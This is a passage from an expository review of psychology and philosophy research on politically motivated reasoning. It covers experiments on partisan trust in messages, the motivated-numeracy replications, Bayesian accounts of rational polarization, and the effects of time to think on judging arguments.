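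In terms of the formula, the difference between 62% and 53% means that a wish had about the same effect as a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. This effect is modest compared with the invented website, where prior beliefs alone produced a 33-point difference in trust between congenial and uncongenial assertions. In Thaler's experiment, the gap was larger among people with stronger party preferences, rising from about 4 points for someone who rated the parties almost equally to about 14 for someone who gave one the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. Thaler cannot tell whether strong partisans want the conclusions more or are swayed more by wanting them, because the experiment measures only the product of φ and the difference in m.

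The messages also changed people's beliefs about the questions. Half the participants could revise their guesses, and they followed congruent messages more often than incongruent ones, though they usually followed both. Once Thaler accounted for how much people trusted each message, there was hardly any difference in how often they followed the two kinds. People may claim trust they do not feel to show support for their party. Thaler argues against this explanation because participants who had already expressed their loyalty in their first guess would have had no reason to move further in the same direction.

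The wish also made people trust Fake News more than True News on political topics, by 6 percentage points. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited them, so a true message usually placed the answer in the less welcome direction, while a false one placed it even further in the direction they preferred.

Thaler's method depends on people reporting their real median. Suppose someone's guess is slightly too cautious, and they actually think there is a 54.5% chance that the answer lies on the side that suits their party. By Bayes' rule, they would then put 54.5% trust in a congruent message and 45.5% in an incongruent one, which would account for the whole 9-point gap. Thaler checked several versions of this problem and found, for example, a similar result among people whose guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds, which suggests that lopsided beliefs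 were not responsible. But he accepts that it is hard to rule out that people guess too quickly, then think of more points for their own side when the message prompts them to reconsider. To explain the result, both Democrats and Republicans would have to do this on most political topics. That would itself be close to the one-sided memory search that Kunda described.

A message of this kind contains no reasons to examine. Participants spent 14.6 seconds on average on the page with a congruent message and 14.8 on the page with an incongruent one. Taber and Lodge's students, by contrast, spent several seconds longer on arguments they disliked. Thaler's experiment therefore shows that a wish can affect trust even when people don't work harder to find flaws, but not how much it affects ratings when they have a full argument to criticise.

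### Teams assigned at random

Democrats and Republicans have spent years hearing different things, so Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski created new groups without that history. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* reports their two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, the researchers gave people a sham personality test and told them that it placed them in Team Spain or Team Greece. They actually assigned the teams at random and left some people without one. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false, including one that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

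People set a lower acceptance threshold for statements that flattered their team's country than for statements that flattered the other. Gawronski's group had found the same pattern with real political groups, where prior beliefs could explain it. That explanation is implausible for Spain and Greece, because people were randomly assigned to teams and the researchers found no difference between the teams in prior knowledge of the two countries.

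Random assignment cannot rule out that joining a team gives people a new belief. Participants thought that their personality had placed them in Team Spain. Someone with a good opinion of themselves might infer that Spain is full of people like them, and so expect it to have done well. That expectation would come from an inference, though an odd one, rather than from a wish. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* describes a design that gives people no information about the groups or facts in question. A week after a first survey, the researchers tell participants that they did well or badly on it, or that their answers were typical or unusual. This feedback is meant to change how much participants need to feel good about themselves or to fit in. They then play a game in which they learn about unemployment and the government deficit.

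The Spanish and Greek teams had existed for only a few minutes, and people had little to lose by being fair to the other country. Real parties matter more to their supporters, but those supporters also know more about the subject, which leaves less room for their wishes to affect their conclusions. The size of the shift in an experiment like this is therefore a poor guide to its size in politics. The experiment also used short claims with a correct answer. A person can accept that Spain has more Nobel laureates because it sounds right, but judging an argument for gun control involves deciding whether its evidence supports its conclusion.

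### Rating the methods before the results

Scientists often hide information that could bias people's judgement, such as by not telling a doctor which patients received a drug. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, applied this idea to judgements of political research in four experiments with 4,010 people. They randomly assigned participants to rate the quality of a study's methods either before or after learning its result. Participants who rated the methods first could not know which side the study would favour, so their ratings served as an impartial benchmark.

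Ratings depended more on politics among people who knew the result than among people with similar attitudes who did not. This comparison helps with a problem in Taber and Lodge's study, where the ratings showed that supporters and opponents disagreed but not who had judged unfairly. Celniker found that the bias came more from marking down unwelcome studies than from marking up welcome ones. Rating the methods first also affected how credible people later found an unwelcome study and how they changed their beliefs in response.

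The comparison rules out some explanations that do not involve the result. Opponents of a policy may judge all research more harshly, or care more about sample size, but they would then be equally harsh before learning the result. The comparison does not, by itself, rule out prior beliefs. A reader who had not yet seen what the invented website asserted would trust it at 50%. That trust rises by 12 points, to 62%, after a congenial assertion and falls by 21 points, to 29%, after an uncongenial one. Even a reader with no preference between the results would therefore depart from the impartial benchmark, and would depart further when the result was uncongenial, as Celniker found.

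How far a prior belief can justify doubts about a study depends on what people are judging. If a summary leaves it unclear whether the researchers were careful, a surprising result is some evidence that they were not. But if it states that the study had 500 participants and a control group, the result gives no new information about either. A person who thought the sample large enough before learning the result and too small afterwards has changed their standard, even if the surprising result gave them good reason to doubt the study on other grounds.

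Celniker and Ditto also measured whether people supported a policy separately from whether they thought it worked. Among people who knew the result, preferences and prior beliefs each predicted ratings, even after controlling for the other. If people were only applying their prior beliefs, their preferences should have added nothing. This is the best evidence in these experiments for a directional goal, but it depends on how well the researchers measured prior beliefs. A few survey questions capture only part of what someone believes. Since people tend to support policies that they think work, a question about support may also measure some of the belief that the other questions missed. The researchers also could not assign preferences at random, as they did with whether people saw the result early or late.

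This approach also works better for research than for ordinary political arguments. Researchers can describe a survey or an experiment without revealing what it found. But an argument that gun control violates the right to self-defence has no separate method to rate in advance, because anyone who reads it learns which side it is on.

### Real arguments in a different order

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with real political arguments. They object that little political information resembles Thaler's messages, and that ratings of persuasiveness cannot separate motives from prior beliefs. Their test relies on the fact that the order of the evidence does not matter under Bayes' rule, because multiplying prior odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order. But if one piece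 of information makes a person want to believe something, it could distort how they interpret the next.

In one study, people judged real proposals from American ballots. They read reasons for or against each proposal and learned which party's politicians supported it. The researchers randomly varied which party that was and whether people learned it before or after reading the reasons. If people dismiss the reasons against a proposal because they already know their party supports it, the party's support should have more influence when they learn about it first.

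The familiar signs of bias all appeared. People found reasons more persuasive if they agreed with their own prior opinion or with their party's apparent position. Learning that their party supported a proposal had more than twice as large an effect on how they intended to vote as reading a reason in its favour. But the order in which people received this information made no detectable difference to their opinions or to which reasons they remembered, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. People can therefore rate real arguments for their own side as more persuasive even when the test for motives detects no effect. People who think their party usually supports good policies would do this without any wish to defend the party.

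The test could still miss some motives. A person who dislikes a proposal before the experiment starts will want to reject the reasons for it, whichever order the researchers choose. Order effects can only reveal a wish that begins during the experiment, when people learn their party's position. Little and Nunnari's result therefore casts more doubt on party cues as a source of motivated reasoning than on the feelings about issues that Taber and Lodge had in mind. People might also recall the reasons and reinterpret them once they learn their party's position.

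In the other study, the researchers gave no information about parties. They randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal, and told some of them their side before they read the information and others only afterwards. Among people who learned their side afterwards, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Writing an argument seems to have changed people's opinions by itself, and knowing their side while reading increased the effect. Random assignment means the two sides had the same prior beliefs on average, so those beliefs cannot explain the increase.

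People who knew their side early also made more use of the information that favoured it when they wrote their arguments. They remembered it only slightly better, and the difference could have been due to chance. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians, who spend much of their time arguing, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. Taber and Lodge's students were in between, since they had stated a position but did not have to argue for it.

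## When rating the other side's arguments lower is irrational

Knowing what caused a low rating does not settle whether the rating was reasonable. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Thomas Kelly mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted to conclude that people have free will and openly looked for flaws in the arguments against it. If Nozick found a real flaw, he had as good a reason to reject the argument as someone who was sorry to find the same flaw. A reader who counts the same doubt about a source twice makes a mistake even if they have no preferred conclusion.

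Taber and Lodge were sympathetic to two views of their own results. On one view, people have put time and thought into their political attitudes and may reasonably trust them more than a new argument, especially one from opponents who are trying to win. Someone who agrees could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout Taber and Lodge's article. On the other view, people who distort new information until it always supports what they already thought cannot learn from it. If they judge evidence only by its conclusion, no evidence could show them that they were wrong.

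Taber and Lodge suggest that skepticism becomes bias when it is unreasonably resistant to change, and especially when it leads people to avoid information. This leaves open what counts as unreasonable, and they doubt that experiments can settle it, because experiments can't show when people should change their minds. Rating both sides' arguments similarly doesn't prove that someone is reasoning well, either. The students who knew least about politics showed little bias, but their attitudes were no more moderate than anyone else's, so Taber and Lodge attribute this to a lack of motivation and of the knowledge needed to argue back.

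### Dismissing an argument or examining it

Kelly imagines Cebes, who believes that people have no immortal souls, hearing Socrates argue that they do. Cebes might reason that the conclusion is false, so the argument must be flawed, and give it no more thought. Or his suspicion might lead him to examine the argument unusually closely and notice that Socrates has used a word in two senses. He would have missed this if he had no opinion about souls. But his reason for rejecting the argument is now the flaw itself, which is equally serious whoever finds it.

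Kelly calls the dismissive approach dogmatism and rejects the argument for it, which is that if capital punishment deters murder, any evidence that it does not is misleading and should be ignored. A friend of the philosopher C. S. Peirce used this reasoning when he begged Peirce not to read a newspaper, in case Peirce stopped believing in free trade. Kelly replies, following Gilbert Harman, that the new evidence may leave people no longer justified in their belief, and so no longer justified in calling the evidence misleading. It is sometimes reasonable to reject an argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. Zeno's contemporaries could do this with his arguments that nothing moves because they were so sure that things do move, but nobody can be that sure about the effects of gun control.

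Dogmatism also makes people's conclusions depend on the order in which they see the evidence, which Kelly assumes should make no difference. Suppose a reader with no opinion on the permit law reads on one website that it worked and on another that it didn't, and each website has an even chance of being reliable. Under Bayes' rule, the reader ends up 50% confident that the law worked and trusts both websites less than before. A reader who counts their doubts about the second website twice ends up 60% confident if the positive claim came first and 40% confident if the denial did.

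Lord, Ross and Lepper defended giving more credit to studies that agree with a well-founded belief. Kelly rejects this because it makes a person's conclusion depend on the order in which they saw the evidence. His objection is too sweeping, because a Bayesian reader also trusts a source less when it reports something surprising. But such a reader must then reconsider the earlier source too, in light of the later evidence.

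### Looking for other explanations

People who doubt a conclusion also look harder for other explanations for the facts. Suppose shootings fall after a city passes a permit law. A supporter credits the law and stops there, while an opponent keeps thinking and remembers that the city also hired more police. If a fall is 60% likely if the law works and 20% likely if it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 3. If the extra police make a fall 40% likely even if the law doesn't work, the ratio drops to 1.5.

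The supporter may find a similar weakness in a study suggesting that the law failed. After reading both studies, the supporter goes from 80% to 89% and the opponent from 20% to 11%, just as the biased readers did in the earlier polarization example. But each has used the correct ratio, given the explanations they have thought of. Kelly's premise is that how strongly evidence supports a claim depends on which rival explanations a person is aware of. Two people who have read the same studies can therefore have different evidence in a broader sense and reasonably disagree.

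Kelly adds that anyone who knows people search in this lopsided way must allow for it. The supporter should suspect that they would also have found a problem in the favourable study if they had examined it equally hard. If they expect that this problem would have halved that study's ratio too, they lose the extra confidence, because their odds return to 4 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 4, or 80%.

Kelly argues that people who do not know their search was lopsided can still be reasonable. He compares them to someone who thinks badly of a man called Leopold because their only informant passed on all the bad stories about him and none of the good ones. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since people who search unevenly do the selecting themselves.

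Kelly also points out that scientists spend more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it, and few people call this unreasonable. But Taber and Lodge note that science has safeguards, such as peer review, that an ordinary reader of political arguments lacks.

This defence covers only objections that are sound and that the reader has weighed correctly. Some objections in the experiments were neither sound nor correctly weighed. Quite a few of Taber and Lodge's students wrote only that they liked or disliked an argument, and Edwards and Smith's most emotional readers repeated their objections, which did not make them any stronger.

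### When ideal reasoners move apart

Kelly's readers disagree because they have thought of different explanations. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that ideal reasoners' beliefs can diverge even if they agree on how a situation works, because they may disagree about some further fact that affects what the evidence means. For example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

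Jern and colleagues apply this idea to the capital punishment experiment. Suppose a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. An opponent thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters murder and an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if expert opinion is correct, but only half the time if expert opinion is wrong, because researchers' expectations then bias their results.

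Both people then read one study on each side. The probability of this pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. The conflict therefore suggests that the experts are wrong, and each reader thinks the experts are probably on the other side. By Bayes' rule, the supporter's confidence rises to 88% and the opponent's falls to 12%.

The result depends heavily on assuming that both sides expect experts to disagree with them. If each side thought it 80% likely that experts agreed with them, the same calculation would move them closer together, to 69% and 31%. The belief that experts are on one's own side may well be more common. In a 2011 experiment by Kahan and colleagues, people were more likely to regard a scientist as an expert if the scientist took their group's view, even when qualifications were equal. Jern and colleagues do not claim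 that the original participants reasoned in the way they modeled, only that the results cannot rule it out.

They also tested whether people can reason this way when nothing political is at stake. They told 417 people about a patient with one of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes. Participants saw how common each disease was, said which class was more likely, and then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, one test pointed to a common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the less likely class. An ideal reasoner would doubt the test that pointed to the rare disease and become more certain of their first answer.

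When the researchers reminded people that the two tests could not both be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests named only the class of disease. Without the reminder, people most often became less certain. Beliefs thus shifted somewhat in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but many people did not follow the rule.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), repeated the experiment with 314 people. An ideal reasoner's confidence should have risen from 65% to just over 80%. More people became more certain (45%) than in the control group (31%), but the average change in certainty was about the same in both groups. In a second experiment with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues told some participants that one of the answers would mean a 5% rise in their taxes. This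 made no significant difference to how they changed their beliefs. People moved apart less than ideal reasoners would, so it is doubtful that ideal reasoning alone explains why political opponents sometimes move apart.

### Polarization that people can see coming

People in the disease experiment could not predict how the tests would change their beliefs, since different results would have changed them in the opposite direction. Political and philosophical opinions are sometimes easier to predict. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford, and had no view on a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard did not, so he could predict what he would come to believe at each university.

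Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that models like that of Jern and colleagues cannot justify such a change. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, people's present confidence in a claim must equal the average confidence they expect to have after responding rationally to new evidence. If they expect that evidence to raise their confidence on average, they should already be more confident.

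Dorst drops the assumption that rational people always know how confident their evidence entitles them to be. He calls evidence ambiguous when it leaves them unsure how confident to be. His example is a puzzle in which people see a few letters with gaps between them and have to judge whether any word fits. People who find a word can be certain that one fits, while those who don't may have missed it.

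Suppose half of such puzzles have a solution, and a person finds it in half of those, or a quarter of all puzzles. If they know exactly how good they are, failing to find a word should lower their confidence that there is one to 33%, and their average confidence stays at 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% = 50%. But Dorst thinks that people who are unsure what their failure means can reasonably stay near 50%. If they drop only to 45%, the average rises to 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 45% = 59%. They can expect this rise before they see the puzzle, even though trying to solve it will, on average, make their confidence more accurate.

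Looking for flaws in an argument can be like looking for the missing words, because finding one is clear evidence while failing to find one is ambiguous. An opponent of gun control may find it easier to recognise flaws in arguments for it than in arguments against it. Each argument they examine can be expected to make their beliefs more accurate, but after examining many, they may still end up more opposed to gun control. Dorst largely accepts what psychologists report about how people polarize, and rejects only their conclusion that it is irrational.

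Kelly's argument depends on people being rationally unsure what a fruitless search means. Someone who has done hundreds of word puzzles and checked the answers can learn their success rate, and should then lower their confidence to 33%. Readers can rarely check their judgments of political arguments this way, so the uncertainty is more plausible there. But readers who know they find flaws mainly in the other side's arguments have learned something about how they search, and Kelly would expect them to correct for it.

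### Press secretaries or trusting listeners

An ideal reasoner could polarize, but actual partisans may do so for other reasons. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, Daniel Williams (2023) argues that party loyalty acts as a motive, and he treats whether it does as a separate question from whether partisans are rational. He also distinguishes following the evidence from serving one's own goals. If people have the social stake in their beliefs that Kahan describes, ignoring the evidence can be bad reasoning and still benefit them.

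Williams argues that supporting a party makes people want to advocate for it, so they unconsciously act as its press secretaries, starting from the party's position and looking for the best case for it. This could explain why Americans' views on abortion help predict their views on the minimum wage, though the two issues have little to do with each other. Williams concedes that this pattern alone proves nothing about motives, since supporters of different parties also hear different news and trust different people.

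*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (*Social Epistemology*, 2024) offers a rival explanation, in which partisans want the truth and infer that their own side is more likely to have it. People judge a source by whether it is competent and means well. Someone who shares their values seems to them more competent to judge what a policy should achieve, and may know from experience how it affects people like them. Opponents also have more reason to mislead when an issue is highly political. Someone who wants the truth should therefore distrust the other side more as an issue becomes more polarized.

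Critics doubt that shared politics is such a good guide. Worsnip points out that politicians can exploit their own supporters too. Woodard objects that people often take their values from their party, in which case sharing those values is no sign that the party is right. Levendusky studied cases in which people's party and their position on an issue no longer matched. People changed their position to match their party in 53% of these cases and changed party in only 28%. But people who trusted their party's judgement on policy would also change their position, so these figures don't establish whether people take their values from their party.

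Trust can explain why people believe claims from their own side. It explains the ratings in Edwards and Smith's experiment less well, because students had to judge only whether a conclusion followed from its premise, which they could do without trusting anyone. Little and Nunnari's results give Williams's account mixed support. Having a side to argue for made people read like press secretaries, but knowing their own party's position did not.

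### People who know they are biased

Kelly's excuse for people who search unevenly applies only if they do not know they are doing it. Kunda thought people generally do not notice, and Taber and Lodge agreed. But Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people sometimes do notice. Cusimano and Lombrozo call a belief biased if considerations unrelated to its accuracy, such as its moral benefits, helped to produce it.

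Cusimano and Lombrozo asked 122 American adults about claims such as whether God exists and whether genetically modified food is safe, and asked another 225 about different claims. People were more inclined to believe morally good claims, and felt more justified in believing them, than their own view of the evidence would predict. In later studies, the researchers led people into morally motivated reasoning. These participants recognised that moral concerns had influenced them but still thought they had reasoned as they should. People usually see more bias in others than in themselves, but these participants did not.

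In the doctoral thesis *Believe What You Will*, William Jettinghoff (2025) also found that many people approve of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence their factual beliefs. Only those who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias. But even people who said that only evidence should count were more willing to treat an anecdote as evidence when Jettinghoff gave them a moral motive to do so.

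Jettinghoff argues that this willingness to promote weak evidence is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian defence, which mostly concerns the closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence. This slightly overstates the problem, because someone who already believes a conclusion also has some reason to find a supporting anecdote more credible. The experiments that supplied a moral motive are more persuasive than those that relied on the conclusions people already preferred.

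People who knowingly let moral concerns shape a factual belief cannot use Kelly's excuse. They could reply that a belief's moral value is a good reason to hold it, and Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether people ought to be biased in this way. But that reply would not justify a low score in Taber and Lodge's experiment. The students had to rate how strong each argument was, and an argument's strength does not depend on whether its conclusion would be morally bad to believe.

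## Whether knowledge and reasoning skill increase the bias

Democrats and Republicans disagree about the dangers of climate change, the risks of fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Disagreement on such questions tends to be widest among people with the most education, scientific knowledge or skill with numbers. This is surprising if such people are better at working out what the evidence shows.

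Kunda suggested that people who are better at constructing justifications may be more biased, as Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students seemed to be. If bias instead comes from careless thinking, skilled reasoners should catch their own mistakes and be less biased. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment to decide between these predictions.

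### A table that invites a mistake

They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what it had found. In one version, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better (not shown to participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

A smaller share of people got better with the cream than without it. McGill University's *When Numbers Get Politicized* works through this comparison of shares, which is the right one because many more people used the cream than did without it. The cream can seem to work from the counts alone, because 223 of the people who used it got better and only 75 got worse, and more than twice as many people got better with it as without it.

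Other participants saw the same four numbers, but the rows now showed cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. For both topics, the researchers also swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer, but the quick reading was still wrong in every version.

Kahan and colleagues predicted that numeracy, or skill with numbers, would help people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. If the table seems at first glance to show that a gun ban increased crime, a Democrat has a reason to look again and may then work out that the ban did better than no ban. A Democrat whose first, mistaken impression is that the ban worked has less reason to check it.

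Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream table, people who scored higher on a nine-question numeracy test did better, whatever their politics. On the gun table, the researchers compared people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three. When the table showed that crime rose, the more numerate conservative Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer than the less numerate ones, but only 3 points more likely when it showed that crime fell. For liberal Democrats, the advantage was 32 points when crime fell and 11 when it rose. As a result, the gap in correct answers between people whose politics fit the correct answer and people whose politics didn't was 25 points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate.

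When the correct answer suited them, more numerate people got it right more often than less numerate people, so people were not simply giving their party's answer without looking at the numbers.

The difference between the two gaps, 20 points, had a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been quite small. Prior beliefs could also produce the pattern. Someone who expects gun bans to reduce crime has a reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, even if they have no preference about the result, and a numerate person is more likely to find the mistake. One surprising result suggests that expectations did matter. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was that the ban had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides expected the ban to fail.

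A wider gap among numerate people also does not necessarily mean that their wishes influence them more. Suppose the quick answer is wrong, and everyone rechecks the table 70% of the time when that answer is unwelcome and 30% of the time when it is welcome. Skilled people who recheck find the right answer 80% of the time, unskilled people 30% of the time, and everyone else gives the quick answer. Skilled people will then be right 56% of the time when the correct answer suits them and 24% when it does not, compared with 21% and 9% for unskilled people. The gap is 32 points for the skilled and 12 for the unskilled, even though their wishes change how often they recheck by the same amount.

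### Later tests with the same kind of table

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Like the original participants, people read the political table less accurately than the neutral one. But numeracy did not make the political bias worse, according to *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), which Persson co-wrote. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans tables about immigration and likewise found no greater polarization among more numerate people.

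*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent study that reproduced the original finding, in Australia, six that failed to do so, and three with mixed results, including Persson's. Kahan and Peters had replied to early failures that small samples of volunteers did not represent ordinary Americans well enough to show the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a randomly drawn panel of Americans, and checked with one of the original researchers that this panel would meet the objection. They kept the original numbers in the table but used five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and higher taxes.

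People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, but their advantage was almost the same whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, an answer that suited people's politics raised accuracy by 19 points among those with below-average numeracy and by only 2 points among the rest, though this difference could be due to chance.

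These results contradict both predictions about bias. Numerate people were more accurate, but they showed the same gap between welcome and unwelcome answers as other people. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, found the same pattern in two British studies with 556 and 1,198 people. Each person read two invented studies of rules to cut carbon dioxide emissions, one in which the rules worked and one in which they backfired. Numerate people were better at recognising that the invented studies had opposite results, but numeracy was unrelated to how much people's attitudes biased their answers.

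The remaining bias could come from prior beliefs. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for people's prior beliefs about the policy, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only slightly, to 8.1 points, and an answer that matched the person's prior belief added another 6.1 points. This is some evidence for a directional goal, though a short survey measures beliefs imperfectly. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found signs of the original effect in a sample of 1,000 adults, but only when they classified people by their prior attitude to gun control rather than by their politics. The attitude question asked whether gun control was likely to increase or decrease crime, so it was about what people expected the table to show.

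People may also rely on their existing beliefs because the arithmetic is tedious. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) showed people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms had increased support for extremism in German towns, then showed it again with help. Instructions for the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. A second look alone does not explain the larger improvement, since people saw the table twice in both experiments. Having to do the calculation seems to matter more than knowing how to do it.

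### Changing one's mind by the right amount

In Kahan's experiment, people judged whether a reasoning test measures open-mindedness, and politics affected their judgements most among those who had scored highest on the test themselves. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, tested whether high scorers also change their beliefs in a more biased way. They used a version of the same test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer.

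Participants estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each estimate they saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", knowing that this verdict was right two times in three. Later they estimated the probabilities again. Bayes' rule gives the correct second estimate. Someone who starts at 60% has odds of 1.5, and a verdict of "TRUE" has a likelihood ratio of 2, so their new odds should be 3, or 75%.

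Among 501 people, those with higher test scores came closer to the correct figure. They also gave more weight to welcome verdicts and less to unwelcome ones than low scorers did, but this doesn't show greater bias, because low scorers gave welcome verdicts too little weight and unwelcome ones too much. For example, a low scorer might start at 60% and move to 71% after a welcome "TRUE", but to 39% after an unwelcome "FALSE", when the correct answers are 75% and 43%. A high scorer who gives exactly those answers is unbiased, but moves further towards the welcome verdict and less far towards the unwelcome one. Researchers who only compared the two people would therefore mistake the high scorer's accuracy for bias.

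Participants might not have believed that the verdicts were right two times in three, so in another study, with 1,004 people, Tappin and colleagues asked participants how reliable they thought the verdicts were and calculated the correct change in belief from each person's estimate. This time people generally changed their beliefs too little, but high scorers again came closer to the correct change. This relationship was weak in both studies.

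This method measures beliefs directly, but the verdicts, like Thaler's messages, contained no arguments that skilled reasoners could criticise to defend their side. Tappin and colleagues also note that their statements, such as one about wages under Obama, did not concern entrenched disputes like gun control. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that good reasoners are more biased in general, but not against Taber and Lodge's finding about arguments.

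### Thinking longer about climate arguments

People who do well on reasoning tests differ from others in many ways, including what they already know. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) avoided this problem by varying how much thinking people could do. In two studies with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans, participants said how far they agreed with three arguments that humans are causing dangerous climate change and three against. Some could take as long as they liked, but others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read it.

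When people had time to think, their ratings of the arguments followed their existing beliefs about climate change more closely. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, time to think did not make ratings more partisan, which it should have done if people use reasoning to defend their party. Among people who accepted that humans are changing the climate, those with time agreed with the opposing arguments about 8 points less on a 100-point scale than those in a hurry. Among people who rejected it, those with time agreed with the same arguments 13 points more in one study and 10 in the other. Both patterns appeared among Republicans, where believers with time agreed about 6 points less and deniers with time about 14 points more.

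Time to think made no clear difference to how people rated the arguments that humans are responsible. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had heard these arguments before and had already made up their minds about them. In a further survey of 4,733 people, these arguments were more familiar than those on the other side, and across all the arguments, time to think had more effect on ratings of the less familiar ones.

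Another explanation is that people in a hurry had not finished reading, so part of the apparent effect of thinking could come from having time to read the whole argument. The researchers chose 28 seconds because that was about the average time people took in a trial, so many would have needed longer, especially while also remembering dots. Someone who has read only half of an unfamiliar argument may not yet see what is wrong with it, or even what it is arguing for.

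Bago and colleagues think their participants were mostly trying to be accurate by checking new claims against what they knew. But they concede that people defending a cherished belief would have given the same ratings. Whatever the motive, thinking moved deniers further from the scientific consensus.

A team at a 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science announced plans to replicate this work and then vary people's motives. In their abstract, *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), they describe the original result as evidence that thinking increases motivated reasoning, by which they mean judging information in line with one's beliefs. Bago and his colleagues had concluded that the result did not support the idea that people reason to protect their party. The two descriptions are compatible because people can judge information in line with their beliefs without having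 a political motive.

### Knowledge, numeracy and time to think

The climate result looks more like Taber and Lodge's prior attitude effect than like party loyalty. It gives some support to the claim that thinking increases this effect, at least for unfamiliar arguments. The claim that numerate people use their skill to protect their political identity has much less support, since the best test of it found no evidence that they do.

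Political knowledge could still have an effect that numeracy lacks. The skin cream table has one correct answer, and anyone who does the arithmetic properly will find it, even if they dislike it. An argument about gun control has no single correct answer, so someone who knows many facts about guns can keep finding objections, and may find more of them to arguments they dislike. But the evidence is inconsistent. Taber and his colleagues again found more bias among knowledgeable people in 2009, while Bardolph and Coulson found no difference. People who know a lot about politics usually also care about it, and none of these researchers assigned knowledge at random, for example by teaching some participants about an unfamiliar issue.

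The wide disagreement among educated partisans could also arise without skill increasing bias, because they follow the news more closely and hear mostly from their own side. Suppose two undecided people from opposing parties each hear one report about the permit law, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of their own party's view. They end up giving the first person's party's view probabilities of 60% and 40%. Two others each hear five independent reports of the same strength, all favouring their own side. They end up at 88% and 12%, although they gave each report no more weight than the first pair did.

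## What happens when people are pushed to be accurate

Bago and colleagues changed how long people could think about an argument, but not their goal. Other researchers have tried to strengthen the accuracy goal itself by asking people to be fair, telling them they would have to explain their opinions, raising the personal stakes, paying for correct answers or warning them about their own bias. If the bias comes partly from wanting to reach a particular conclusion, a stronger wish to be right should weaken it, unless people use the extra effort to defend their side, as Kunda conjectured.

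### Asking people to be fair and to explain themselves

Taber and Lodge asked all their students to rate the arguments fairly, and the students still favoured their own side. The request may have reduced this bias, but testing that would have required a group of students who were not asked to be fair.

In 2014, Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook published an experiment that varied people's goals as they evaluated a 2007 energy law. Participants read about the law and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. To create a directional goal, the researchers told some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. To create an accuracy goal, they asked others to consider the information even-handedly and to justify their opinion of the law. The rest received no goal. The researchers also varied what they told participants about which party supported the law.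 *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises this experiment and three similar ones on people.

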